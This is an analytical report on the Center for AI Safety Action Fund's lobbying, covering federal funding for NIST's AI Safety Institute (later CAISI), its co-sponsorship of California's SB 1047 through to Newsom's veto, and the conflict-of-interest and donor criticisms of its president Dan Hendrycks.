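In its review of 2024, the Center for AI Safety wrote that the Action Fund had "successfully advocated" for the $10 million by organising a "separate bipartisan congressional letter". It did not name the letter, and both the Senate and House letters fit the description. The Action Fund could easily have helped with both.

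Neither the Senate letter nor the announcements from members' offices mention CAIS, the Action Fund or any other advocacy group. That is weak evidence against the claim, since members have little reason to say who drafted their letters. The Action Fund could also have done the work, since it was already registered to lobby and Krovi had been a chief of staff in Congress, though his background shows only that he had the right contacts. Siviq's copy of the Action Fund's 2024 tax return mentions SB 1047 in its description of the year's programmes but not the $10 million.

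Even if the Action Fund organised the letter, the letter may not have led to the funding. The argument that it did is based on the sequence of events: the institute was new, the senators asked for exactly $10 million, and that sum appeared in the bill two months later.

But the institute also had powerful supporters, including the administration that created it and Cantwell, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee. The senators described in some detail what NIST would do "if funded at $10 million", so someone had probably discussed that figure with the agency before they wrote. Congress might well have provided the money without the Action Fund's help. The Action Fund reportedly helped to organise a successful request, but the evidence does not support saying that it "won $10 million".

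The win also fell short of the House members' request for an "additional" $10 million. Congress instead allowed NIST to use *up to* $10 million a year for the institute, according to a coalition letter published by Public Knowledge (2025), a technology policy group. This did not guarantee that NIST would spend the money on the institute, or necessarily give the agency more money overall. Congress cut NIST's total budget by more than 10 per cent in the same year.

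### The April 2024 letter

On 23 April 2024, more than 80 organisations wrote to the appropriations committees, asking Congress to grant NIST's full request for an additional $47.7 million in the following year's budget "to advance AI research, standards, and testing". This money was for NIST's main research account, so it could have funded other work besides the AI Safety Institute's.

The Federation of American Scientists (2024) named five lead organisations in its press release:

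- Americans for Responsible Innovation, an AI policy group
- BSA | The Software Alliance, a trade association
- the Center for AI Safety
- the Federation of American Scientists itself
- Public Knowledge

The other signatories ranged from Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and Palantir to the American Civil Liberties Union and the Free Software Foundation. Organisations that disagree about how to regulate AI could all support more research and testing by an agency with no power to regulate them. The signatories also complained that many of NIST's buildings were in disrepair and that its researchers were losing time to makeshift repairs and workarounds.

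This is the most prominent funding letter that the Action Fund claims to have organised. CAIS's review says that the Action Fund "organized and co-led" it, but the letter and the press release both name CAIS instead. The Action Fund's staff may have done the work while CAIS lent its better-known name, which would be legal because signing a letter would use very little of CAIS's lobbying allowance.

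The letter did not secure the increase it sought. In January 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Robust Funding for Federal AI Capacity* (2025) was still asking Congress for the $47.7 million. On 15 March, a stopgap law extended the 2024 funding arrangements to the end of September, and NIST kept its permission to spend up to $10 million on the institute.

The April letter cannot have helped win the $10 million either, because Congress had already approved the money when the coalition wrote it. The signatories wrote that they were "encouraged" by the act that included the funding.

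The Action Fund is also said to have put forward 15 proposals for defence and funding bills, but this is unverified. Neither CAIS's 2024 review nor the programme description in the Action Fund's tax return mentions them, and without their titles or text there is no way to tell whether Congress adopted any. It would make sense for an AI group to target the annual defence bill, since Congress often uses it to pass unrelated measures. For example, some of the existing law on NIST's AI work is in the defence act for fiscal 2021. But submitting a proposal is much easier than getting it enacted, so the number of proposals alone is weak evidence of influence.

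### Funding requests after 2024

The coalition tried again in May 2025 with letters to both chambers about fiscal 2026, but it was much smaller, with 24 signatories. Anthropic joined, while Amazon, Microsoft and OpenAI no longer appeared. CAIS and the Action Fund were also missing from the signature list on the Senate letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025). Their absence may not mean much, because BSA, another of the five lead organisations in 2024, did not sign either.

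The remaining groups asked for the same $47.7 million, a figure from the Biden administration's last budget request. NIST had not yet submitted a new budget, and President Trump's outline for the year did not mention the agency's AI work.

In April 2026, the Action Fund, this time under its own name, and 25 other groups signed a House letter on fiscal 2027, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). The groups asked Congress to increase funding for NIST's AI work but gave no figure.

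| Fiscal year | Request | Role of CAIS or the Action Fund | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $10 million for the institute | Action Fund organised a members' letter, according to CAIS | Up to $10 million |
| 2025 | $47.7 million more for NIST's AI work | CAIS co-led the coalition letter | No increase; up to $10 million for the institute again |
| 2026 | The same $47.7 million | Neither signed | $55 million for NIST's AI work, including up to $10 million for CAISI |
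| 2027 | An increase, with no figure | Action Fund signed | Still in draft in the Senate in mid-November 2026 |

The $55 million for 2026 is a total and the $47.7 million was an increase, so the table does not show how close the coalition came to getting what it asked for that year. The cap on CAISI's share has stayed at $10 million for three years, while the models CAISI tests have become far more capable.

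The 2027 figure may be late. The Senate's bill was still a draft awaiting committee action in a print dated 12 November 2026, six weeks into the fiscal year (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Making appropriations for the Departments of Commerce and Justice*, 2026).

### From AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The institute needed a basis in law as well as money. The Commerce Department had created it by administrative decision, so the department could also change or abolish it. The Center for AI Policy warned of this in *It's Time for Congress to Support the AI Safety Institute*. In July 2024, the Action Fund joined a coalition asking Congress to authorise the institute, meaning to establish it in law and define its duties.

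Americans for Responsible Innovation noted in a later appeal that committees in both chambers had approved bills to do it that year, the Future of AI Innovation Act in the Senate and the AI Advancement and Reliability Act in the House. Neither became law before that Congress ended.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, re-established the institute as CAISI, dropping the word "safety" from its name. He did not need a vote in Congress. Much of the institute's work continued, including that of a taskforce it had set up in November 2024 to test AI models for national security risks. By May 2026 the taskforce had members from more than ten agencies, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce*.

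A year after the centre was renamed, the House science committee voted unanimously to advance a bill that would establish it in law. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill, by Obernolte, would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 and rename the centre again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Obernolte called $20 million "insufficient" and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman also favoured more than $20 million. The bill still had to pass the full House and the Senate.

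Authorisation would make the centre harder to abolish but would not fund it. An authorised sum is permission to appropriate money, and the appropriations committees can provide less than that sum or nothing. H.R. 8516, a bill to establish CAISI in law, would require NIST to set up the centre "subject to the availability of appropriations", according to the legislation tracker Bill Sponsor. Groups such as the Action Fund would therefore still have to ask for money every year.

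Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, have also drafted a broader AI bill that would establish CAISI in law, set safety rules for advanced models and override many state AI laws. That trade-off could be awkward for the Action Fund, which has sponsored a state AI bill.

### The proposal to move the institute towards export controls

In March 2025, with the institute's future under Trump uncertain, the Action Fund recommended "potentially repositioning the AI Safety Institute to focus on export control enforcement". It was responding to the administration's request for ideas for its AI Action Plan, and most of its recommendations were about chips, deterrence and industrial competitiveness. The quotation is from the Action Fund's summary of its response, *CAIS AF Submits Recommendations in Response to Administration’s AI Action Plan RFI*.

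Enforcing export controls on advanced AI chips means keeping the chips from buyers who are not allowed to have them. The institute's job was to test AI models. Measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack takes quite different skills from tracing a smuggled shipment of chips.

The suggestion may have been an attempt to save the institute. The Biden administration had created it, it had no legal protection, and its name included the word "Safety", which the new administration soon removed. A role in keeping chips from rivals would have given Trump's officials a reason to preserve it. The word "potentially" suggests that the Action Fund had not settled on a plan.

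Other supporters of NIST's AI work changed their case for it at about the same time. In April 2024 the coalition wanted Congress to fund NIST's work to "safeguard, regulate, and promote AI". In the May 2025 letters, this became "safeguard and promote AI". By April 2026 the signatories were presenting NIST and CAISI as a way to carry out Trump's AI Action Plan.

But those groups changed their description of the work and kept asking for money to do it, while the Action Fund proposed changing the work itself. Its summary includes the suggestion in a list of measures to control chips, with no mention of any threat to the institute and no request for more model testing. Two months later, neither the Action Fund nor CAIS signed the letters asking Congress to fund NIST's AI research and testing. This is consistent with the Action Fund having shifted its priorities to chips and seeing the institute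 as a resource for that campaign.

The institute could also have been useful to the new administration in ways other than export enforcement. It already ran a national security taskforce with the Defense Department and other agencies, so its supporters could have defended it on security grounds without taking it away from testing.

The proposal also had a practical weakness, because moving the institute's entire budget to export control enforcement would have added little to that effort and left nothing for testing models. The Commerce Department already has an export control agency, the Bureau of Industry and Security. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* proposes $414.2 million for it in 2027, about 41 times CAISI's ceiling for 2026. The institute's technical staff might have been more useful than its money, for example in working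 out how to verify a chip's location, but the summary does not describe what they would have done.

The proposal's wording looks more like a temporary change of purpose than a rescue. The Action Fund's undated *Action Fund Policy Priorities* keeps the two jobs separate, calling for a public-private foundation to help the Bureau of Industry and Security enforce export controls and, separately, for American leadership of the international network of AI safety institutes.

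The administration kept the centre working on testing. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (September 2025) described how CAISI had found security problems in both companies' systems. When the Action Fund signed the April 2026 letter, it asked Congress for more money for the same kind of work it had suggested redirecting a year earlier.

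## What did it do as a sponsor of California's SB 1047?

In 2024, the Action Fund co-sponsored SB 1047, the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, a California bill that would have required developers to test their advanced AI models. It was also asking Congress to pay for government tests of such models. State Senator Scott Wiener, a Democrat from San Francisco, wrote the bill. The other sponsors were Encode Justice, a youth-led group now called Encode, and Economic Security California Action, a progressive economic policy group. The legislature passed the bill in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

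### The Action Fund's part in the campaign

The Action Fund wrote to legislators, issued press statements and helped reporters reach experts. It very likely also helped draft the bill, though the evidence for that is weaker.

*SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for a June hearing, quotes part of the Action Fund's letter of support. In the letter, the Action Fund warned that if California did not act, Californians' safety and national security could suffer, and AI's benefits might never arrive. It also promised help for academics and start-ups, presumably through CalCompute, the public computing cluster proposed in the bill.

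Nathan Calvin was a public spokesperson for the Action Fund. When the Senate passed the bill in May, he praised its "clear, predictable, common sense legal standards", in a statement quoted by InfluenceWatch. On the day of the veto, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action (2024) issued a joint release, *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates*, in which Calvin called the decision a "dangerous gamble with the public's safety". The release offered interviews with three professors (Yoshua Bengio, Lawrence Lessig and Stuart Russell), three former OpenAI employees and several actors. It directed reporters to book all the interviews through one contact at CAIS's web domain, so the Action Fund or CAIS was apparently handling press for the whole coalition.

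Astral Codex Ten's *SB 1047 our side of the story*, a blog post based on accounts from anonymous supporters of the bill, credits the three sponsors with many of the bill's specifics. The writer traces CalCompute to the Economic Security group and assumes that CAIS supplied technical expertise, but presents this as a guess.

The committee's analysis is better evidence, because its staff evidently thought the sponsors could explain the bill's text. An early version of the bill exempted harms that would have been about as easy to cause without the AI model. Staff objected that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since the maker could just as easily have used a knife. They then explained that "the author and sponsors" had meant the exemption to cover a model giving out information that anyone could find online. The final version narrowed the exemption along those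 lines.

It is unclear whether anyone from the Action Fund testified at the hearings. Someone may well have, since sponsors of California bills often supply witnesses.

### What it spent in Sacramento

Organisations that lobby California's government report their spending to the secretary of state, separately from federal reports. The Action Fund's state-reported total is unclear. The best available clue is the $281,000 in outside lobbying fees from 2024 that does not appear in its lobbying firms' federal reports. That sum excludes Calvin's pay and the Action Fund's legal fees.

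Some of the bill's opponents had far more to spend. Drawing on state records, LAist's *Why no one spent more than Google to lobby California officials* (2024) reported these sums for July to September 2024:

| Company | Lobbying in California, third quarter of 2024 |
|---|---|
| Google | $10.7 million |
| Amazon | more than $918,000 |
| Meta | nearly $366,000 |

Even Meta's three-month figure is higher than the $281,000 the Action Fund may have spent on outside lobbyists all year. But these companies were lobbying on many bills. Google gave $9.75 million of its total to two groups that were advertising against proposals to make technology companies pay for news. That left about $950,000 for everything else, and Google listed more than 30 bills. Wiener told LAist that most of Google's work against SB 1047 took place online, and that its work inside the Capitol "was not a tidal wave of activity."

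### How the bill would have worked

SB 1047 applied to a small number of very expensive models. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models that took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, if that computing cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices. It also covered some models made by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on new data. If someone fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, the result was a new covered model and that person became its developer.

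To see how the thresholds work, suppose that a chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, or 1.44 × 10^18 an hour.

| | Larger model | Smaller model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations in training | 2 × 10^26 | 1 × 10^25 |
| Chip-hours | 139 million | 6.9 million |
| Cost at $2 an hour | $278 million | $13.9 million |
| Covered? | Yes | No |

The smaller model is about the size of the leading models of mid-2024, such as GPT-4. The committee's staff put GPT-4 at roughly a tenth of the threshold and thought it possible but unlikely that it could cause the kind of harm the bill was meant to prevent.

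The cost condition also meant that whether the bill covered a model depended on the price of computing. If chips rented for 70 cents an hour, the larger model would cost about $97 million to train and the bill would not apply to it, although the model would be just as capable. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* notes that from 2027 a state agency could have changed the number of operations but not the dollar amounts. Only the legislature could have changed the dollar amounts, apart from a yearly adjustment for inflation.

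The harms in question were what the bill called "critical harms":

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- the same level of harm from a model that acts with little human oversight and does something that would be a crime if a person did it
- other harms of comparable gravity

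Before training a covered model, a developer had to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down, and write a safety and security protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for critical harms and when it would order a shutdown. The developer had to publish a redacted copy and let the state attorney general see the full version. Before release, it had to run the tests and record them in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them. It could not release the model if an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained.

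Other duties continued after release. From 2026, an outside auditor would check the developer's compliance every year. A senior executive would have to sign a yearly statement to the attorney general, and the company would have to report any safety incident within 72 hours of learning about it. Incidents included the theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) and a model acting without a user's request.

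The bill also protected employees who told the attorney general or the labor commissioner about violations or serious dangers. These protections extended to contractors and unpaid advisers. Developers also had to give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

The bill would have let the attorney general sue over violations. The civil penalty for a first violation would have been up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, rising to 30 per cent for later ones. For the larger model in the example, the maximums would have been $27.8 million and $83.4 million. These penalties would have applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that merely filed a poor protocol would not have faced a penalty, but the attorney general could still have asked a court to order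 it to comply.

### From introduction to the governor's desk

Wiener introduced the bill on 7 February 2024. It won every vote, according to the action history in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*.

| Date (2024) | Vote | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 April | Senate Judiciary Committee | 9 | 0 |
| 23 April | Senate Governmental Organization Committee | 11 | 0 |
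| 16 May | Senate Appropriations Committee | 5 | 0 |
| 21 May | Full Senate | 32 | 1 |
| 18 June | Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 8 | 0 |
| 2 July | Assembly Judiciary Committee | 9 | 1 |
| 15 August | Assembly Appropriations Committee | 11 | 3 |
| 28 August | Full Assembly | 48 | 16 |
| 29 August | Full Senate, on the Assembly's amendments | 30 | 9 |

Some accounts give the last two votes as 49–15 and 29–9. Those counts appear in two press releases from Senator Scott Wiener's office, *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* and *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*. Members probably added or changed votes after the releases went out.

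Both releases call the votes bipartisan, which is true but suggests more Republican support than there was. The four legislators behind the bill were all Democrats, according to LegiScan's *Votes*, and only a couple of Republicans, including Marie Waldron and Devon Mathis, were among the 48 Assembly members who voted for it.

Opposition grew over the summer even as Wiener made concessions that weakened the bill in several ways. One senator voted against it in May, and nine voted against the amended version in August.

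| | June version | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | New Frontier Model Division under a five-member board | No division; an existing agency writes the rules and a nine-member board approves them |
| Yearly filing | Certification under penalty of perjury | Signed statement to the attorney general |
| Developer's duty | "Reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk | "Reasonable care" to avoid it |
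| Fine-tuned models | 3 × 10^25 operations | The same, and a cost above $10 million |
| Outside audits | From 2028 | From 2026 |

According to Bustamante (2024), in *[US] California Governor vetoes AI safety bill*, Wiener agreed in mid-August to remove the division and the perjury penalty in response to advice from industry. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) had complained to the committee about "potential criminal liability", a complaint that was much weaker without the perjury clause. Without the division, California would have had no new office monitoring AI developers full-time. Much of the division's work would have fallen to the attorney general, who has many other duties.

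The audits, by contrast, would have begun two years earlier than under the June version, but developers would no longer have needed an auditor's certificate before releasing a model.

The changes led Anthropic, which had asked for amendments, to conclude that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

### The coalition

In June the bill had 36 registered supporters besides its sponsors. Most were AI safety groups, small AI companies and investors, with a few exceptions, such as the California branch of the Service Employees International Union. The 19 registered opponents were nearly all business associations. BSA | The Software Alliance, which had helped CAIS lead the NIST funding letter two months earlier, opposed the bill unless Wiener amended it.

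By September the coalition was much broader. The three sponsors' release listed more than 70 academics, more than 120 employees of leading AI companies, more than 180 artists, several large unions and the National Organization for Women. It also reported that more than 4,000 supporters had called the governor's office that month and that more than 7,000 people had signed a petition.

These are the whole coalition's results, and the Action Fund's share is hard to separate out. The advocacy group Accountable Tech ran the petition. Encode Justice recruited more than 100 of the actors, according to the policy writer Dean Ball, quoted in Astral Codex Ten. The same post includes a guess that Dan Hendrycks deserves much of the credit for Elon Musk's endorsement, which is plausible because Hendrycks advises Musk's company xAI. *AISN #45* (2024), the Center for AI Safety's year-in-review newsletter,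 repeats the coalition's totals in its account of the Action Fund's work without specifying who did what.

### How popular was it?

The sponsors counted "77% of California voters" as part of the coalition. That figure comes from a David Binder Research poll, which measured agreement with a description of the bill.

The question described the bill as requiring companies to test the most powerful AI systems before releasing them. If a test showed that a system could be used for catastrophic harm, such as shutting down the power grid or creating biological weapons, the company would have to add "reasonable safeguards" or the attorney general could hold it accountable. This summarized the bill's purpose fairly but left out costs and objections, and few people will say they oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons.

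The poll's named client was the Center for AI Safety. Accounts of the poll also describe the client as a sponsor of the bill, but of the two groups, the Action Fund was the one that sponsored the bill, so it is unclear which paid. If the charity paid, and commissioned the poll for use in lobbying, the cost would probably count towards its lobbying limit.

CalChamber's poll found the opposite, with 28 per cent in favour of the bill and 46 per cent against. CalChamber asked a much more slanted question, telling respondents that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they disobeyed "state bureaucrats", and that such laws could drive jobs out of California. Under the final text, even a repeat offence could have brought a $20 million civil penalty only if the model's computing costs were at least $67 million, and few small start-ups spend close to that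 much.

| Poll | In favour | Against |
|---|---|---|
| David Binder Research, for the Center for AI Safety | 77% | – |
| CalChamber | 28% | 46% |
| Wording agreed by supporters and opponents | 62% | 25% |

The third poll is the most useful because people on both sides of the debate worked out its wording together, according to Astral Codex Ten. A majority still supported the bill, but by 15 points less than in the sponsors' poll. A national YouGov poll for the Economic Security Project, a group linked to another of the sponsors, found 78 per cent support. It used almost the same description as the Binder poll, so it doesn't help much in judging whether that description was fair.

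### The arguments over the bill

Some opponents also attacked the Action Fund's motives, but most of the debate in Sacramento was about the bill itself.

The hardest question was how the bill would affect open models, whose weights anyone can download and alter. CalChamber argued in its letter to the committee that developers would stop releasing these models because they would have to build in a shutdown switch and answer for uses they could not control. The objection about the switch was out of date by the end of June, because the committee's amendments required a developer to be able to shut down only the copies it controlled. According to the staff analysis, the models that open-source programmers downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

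The second half was harder to answer. A developer still had to take reasonable care that altered versions of its model would not cause critical harm, and altering a model takes little computing power. The committee's staff illustrated this with a rough calculation. Leaked figures suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. OpenAI advised that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behaviour after about 200,000 tokens, one 65-millionth as many. Yet the original developer remained responsible until someone else had added nearly a third of the threshold's computing power. "It is not clear that this is possible," the staff wrote. Their amendments postponed the problem by letting a state agency adjust the threshold from 2027.

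The final text also appears to have a gap here. It treats a fine-tuned copy as a "derivative", for which the original developer is responsible, only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. On a literal reading, a copy that someone fine-tuned for $50,000 is neither a derivative nor a new covered model. This looks like a drafting mistake, because the June version had no such condition and people were worried about cheap alterations.

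CAIS was also working on the problem technically. In 2024 its researchers developed safeguards for open models that are meant to survive fine-tuning, and CAIS said that reliably removing hazardous knowledge would make open models much more viable. If such methods worked well, a developer could release a model openly and still show that it had taken reasonable care. If they didn't, the bill might have kept the most capable models closed. The bill was therefore a possible threat to open models, even if supporters could reasonably say that a model that helps people make biological weapons should stay closed.

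Liability was a broader version of the same dispute. CalChamber wanted the law to hold the person who misuses a model responsible, and to regulate "high-risk applications" instead of the technology. This works for many products but, as Astral Codex Ten argues, it works badly for terrorism, because a group that wants to build a weapon will not obey a rule about how to use AI, so the developer may be the only party the law can influence. Supporters also said that developers already had a duty of reasonable care under ordinary negligence law, but the bill added to that duty by spelling out what developers had to do and letting the attorney general seek penalties linked to the cost of the model.

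The claim that the bill would crush start-ups was weaker. *Guide to SB 1047*, by the newsletter writer thezvi, put the bill's spending thresholds first: $100 million in computing for a new model, or $10 million for fine-tuning a covered one. Almost no start-up spends that much. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, argued more subtly that the bill favoured the largest existing models and others built on them, and so would leave fewer newcomers. Start-ups that build on free models from bigger companies might also have suffered if those companies became more cautious.

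A related theory was that big AI companies wanted the bill because it would burden their rivals. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, which is good evidence against that motive, though the bill could still have burdened their rivals.

Opponents also argued that AI safety was a job for the federal government. After the veto, CalChamber's *2025 California Business Issues* (2025) maintained that these were "global issues warranting federal solutions" and that the federal government was already acting. Wiener replied that Congress was paralysed and that the companies' voluntary promises were unenforceable. The bill's drafters had tried to limit any conflict by having it give way wherever federal law overrode it and by requiring California's rules to be at least consistent with guidance from NIST and the US AI Safety Institute. The Action Fund was lobbying for that institute's budget at the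 same time. Its federal and state campaigns complemented each other, because a well-funded institute would have written the guidance and California would have given it some legal weight.

### Why Newsom vetoed it

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that a "California-only approach may well be warranted", especially if Congress did nothing, and agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected to the bill's criteria for what to regulate.

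Newsom's first objection was that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous, and that the bill might give the public "a false sense of security". Wiener complained that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. Astral Codex Ten doubted that anyone really held Newsom's view, since the bill's critics had mostly wanted fewer models covered. That is a fair account of the politics, but Newsom had found a real weakness in the text. If a model that cost $20 million to train turned out to be capable of critical harm, the bill would not have applied to it, however far the state agency lowered the threshold for computing operations. The committee's staff had warned in June that fixing this might take a new law.

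Newsom's second objection was that the bill ignored how people used a large model, applying "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" whether or not the system made critical decisions or handled sensitive data. CalChamber had written something similar to the committee in June. This objection is less convincing than his first, because the bill's central duties concerned mass casualties and comparable disasters. A company using a covered model to summarise emails would not have needed a separate safety case for that use. The developer would have had to assess the model, and it makes sense to do that before anyone knows how people will use it.

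The governor also wanted any law to be based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, and he pointed to the AI Safety Institute's work on national security risks. Wiener called it "patently absurd" to suggest that the bill had no empirical basis, and said he would have welcomed the governor's advice while there was still time to amend it.

Astral Codex Ten instead attributes the veto to Newsom's wish to please wealthy technology investors, above all Ron Conway, a donor who had helped him survive a recall election in 2021. The post says that Conway "apparently" lobbied against the bill. It shows that Newsom had a political reason to listen to Conway, but offers no direct evidence that this was why he vetoed the bill. CalChamber thanked the governor and said the bill would have stifled innovation.

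The legislature could have overridden the veto with the votes of 27 senators and 54 Assembly members, two-thirds of each chamber. The bill had received 30 votes in the Senate but only 48 in the Assembly, six too few for an override. The deadline passed on 30 November 2024 without an override. A year later California enacted SB 53, which ETO's *Exploring California's 2024 AI Bills in AGORA* (2025) describes as a pared-down version of SB 1047.

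## Why was the sponsor itself criticised, and what state work followed the veto?

Critics of SB 1047 attacked its sponsors as well as its text, saying that Dan Hendrycks, the Action Fund's president, could profit from the bill through a company he had co-founded, and that the campaign served a few rich donors. Hendrycks had a conflict of interest until July 2024, when he agreed to give up his stake. The complaint about donors is partly right, but it applies more to Jaan Tallinn than to the two men its author named. Since the veto, the Action Fund does not appear to have sponsored another state bill, and it was not among the registered supporters of SB 53, which California enacted in 2025.

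### The Gray Swan dispute

The company was Gray Swan AI, which sells tools for making AI systems safer and more secure. It announced itself on 16 July 2024, two weeks after Hendrycks testified for SB 1047 before the Assembly Judiciary Committee. People online soon suggested that he stood to gain from the bill. On 19 July, Brandon Gorrell set out the full case in Pirate Wires (2024), a technology and politics publication.

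Gorrell argued that the Action Fund had written the bill "in all but name" and that Hendrycks could make money from it, because AI developers would need products like Gray Swan's to comply. If Gray Swan's tests became the industry standard, Hendrycks could also gain power over the companies that had to pass them.

The claim about who wrote the bill rested on a podcast interview that Nathan Calvin, the Action Fund's senior policy counsel, had given in May. Calvin said that Wiener had released a statement of intent in 2023 and asked the sponsors to help with "fleshing that out". He described their part as technical advice and said that Wiener and his staff made the final decisions. This confirms that the Action Fund helped shape the bill, but not that it wrote it. Goldman (2024), in *Elon Musk’s xAI safety whisperer just became an advisor to Scale AI*, writes that Hendrycks himself had a big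 role in drafting the bill.

Calvin also explained that CAIS set up the Action Fund because policymakers, including Wiener, kept contacting CAIS, which wanted "a vehicle that could do more direct policy work". After hearing from Calvin, Pirate Wires corrected its order of events to say that Wiener contacted CAIS, CAIS created the Action Fund, and Wiener then asked the Action Fund to co-sponsor the bill. Wiener's interest was therefore one reason for creating the Action Fund, but not the only one, since it had registered to lobby Congress by September 2023.

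### Would the bill have brought Gray Swan business?

The bill would have made developers of the largest models hire an independent auditor every year. According to the law firm Winston & Strawn, the auditor would have assessed whether the developer had complied with the bill and whether its internal controls worked.

Hendrycks replied that these would be audits of the kind an accounting firm such as PwC does. An auditor would check whether a company had run the tests it said it had, not whether the tests were good enough. He added that Gray Swan did not plan to offer such audits, and that as an adviser he had no part in any such effort.

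His description of the audits fits the text of the bill. But Gorrell pointed out that an auditor can only check tests that someone has run. A developer could use Shade, a tool sold by Gray Swan, to produce the test results, then hire PwC to audit them. This is a better argument than the claim about auditing, because the bill mainly required developers to test models before release, which would have created demand for testing tools even without an audit. Gorrell also noted that Gray Swan's website called Hendrycks "Co-founder & Chief Strategy Advisor", a grander title than the "advisor" he used in his posts.

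The market would have been small at first, because few companies make models expensive enough to have been covered by the bill. Gray Swan could also find customers without the bill, and had already won a contract worth about £129,000 from the British government. Gorrell saw that contract as a sign that the company was getting close to regulators and might one day promote a similar law in Britain, but he offered no evidence of such a plan.

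On 25 July, six days after the article, Gray Swan (2024) announced that Hendrycks would divest his entire financial stake "to avoid even the appearance of a financial conflict". He would stay on as an unpaid adviser without equity. The company said it took no position on SB 1047, would never be a compliance auditor and had a business model that did not depend on the bill. That may well have been true of its plans, but developers could still have used its products to meet the bill's testing duties.

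Hendrycks seems to have kept his word. When he became an adviser to the data-labelling company Scale AI in November 2024, for $12 a year, he told Fortune that he had no equity there or in his other advisory roles. This is his own statement, and Gray Swan did not disclose in its announcement how large the stake was or who would receive it.

Some accounts greatly overstate what Hendrycks gave up. Astral Codex Ten first credited him with giving away about $20 million in AI company equity over the dispute, then corrected this in a footnote. His Gray Swan stake was worth far less. The $20 million was xAI equity that Hendrycks says he turned down. The bill might have regulated xAI, but xAI would not have sold compliance tools.

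### How far does the charge hold?

Hendrycks had a real conflict of interest in the first half of the campaign. Soon after Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024, Hendrycks publicly defended it and linked to a page, paid for by the Action Fund, that urged people to contact their legislators. Gray Swan had not yet launched publicly when he testified on 2 July, so legislators could have known about his stake in the company only if someone had told them. He should have disclosed or sold the stake before then. It is unclear whether he disclosed it.

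There is much less evidence that the money influenced him. He had been warning about catastrophic risks from AI since before the bill existed, and he chose to give up the stake and keep campaigning. Someone who wanted the bill mainly for profit would have had little reason to do that. By the time the full Assembly voted in late August, he had publicly committed to having no financial interest in Gray Swan.

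The charge also concerned Hendrycks personally. There is no sign that the Action Fund owned a stake in Gray Swan or would have earned money from its sales. But the board was so small that Varun Krovi was probably the only other director who could review the president's conflict of interest.

Some of the bill's opponents also had financial interests at stake. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, wrote a Fortune article opposing SB 1047, which Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress cited. Astral Codex Ten, whose author supported the bill, complained that neither the article nor the politicians mentioned that Li had founded a billion-dollar AI start-up backed by Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that was campaigning against the bill. That doesn't excuse Hendrycks, but his possible gains from Gray Swan were small compared with the investments that some opponents were protecting.

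### Whose money was behind the campaign?

The newsletter From the New World warned that California was at risk of capture by an "extreme ideology" of existential AI safety. It named Sam Bankman-Fried, the convicted founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz as donors behind this ideology. A later issue said the bill served only the "billionaire donors" of "AI Doom".

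Both men had been prominent donors to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Many of its members regard advanced AI as a threat to human survival. Gorrell also linked CAIS to the movement, writing that it had received about $10 million from Open Philanthropy, which he called the movement's philanthropy arm. The amount is about right, though most of the money came from Moskovitz's foundation, which Open Philanthropy advised.

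These grants went to the charity, and Open Philanthropy had decided to end its support by October 2023, about four months before Wiener introduced the bill. There is no known grant from Moskovitz to the Action Fund, though he could have given to it privately.

CAIS had also received money from FTX. Bloomberg reported in October 2023 that, according to FTX's bankruptcy managers, the company had paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022, about eight times what CAIS spent in all of 2022. The managers of a bankrupt company can try to recover gifts it made before it failed, but it is unclear whether CAIS returned any of this money. FTX could not have funded the Action Fund directly, because it collapsed in November 2022, eight months before the Action Fund existed.

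The charge would be better founded if it named Tallinn, the Action Fund's largest known donor. It could not have campaigned on the same scale without him, but his grants do not show that he chose the bill or influenced its contents.

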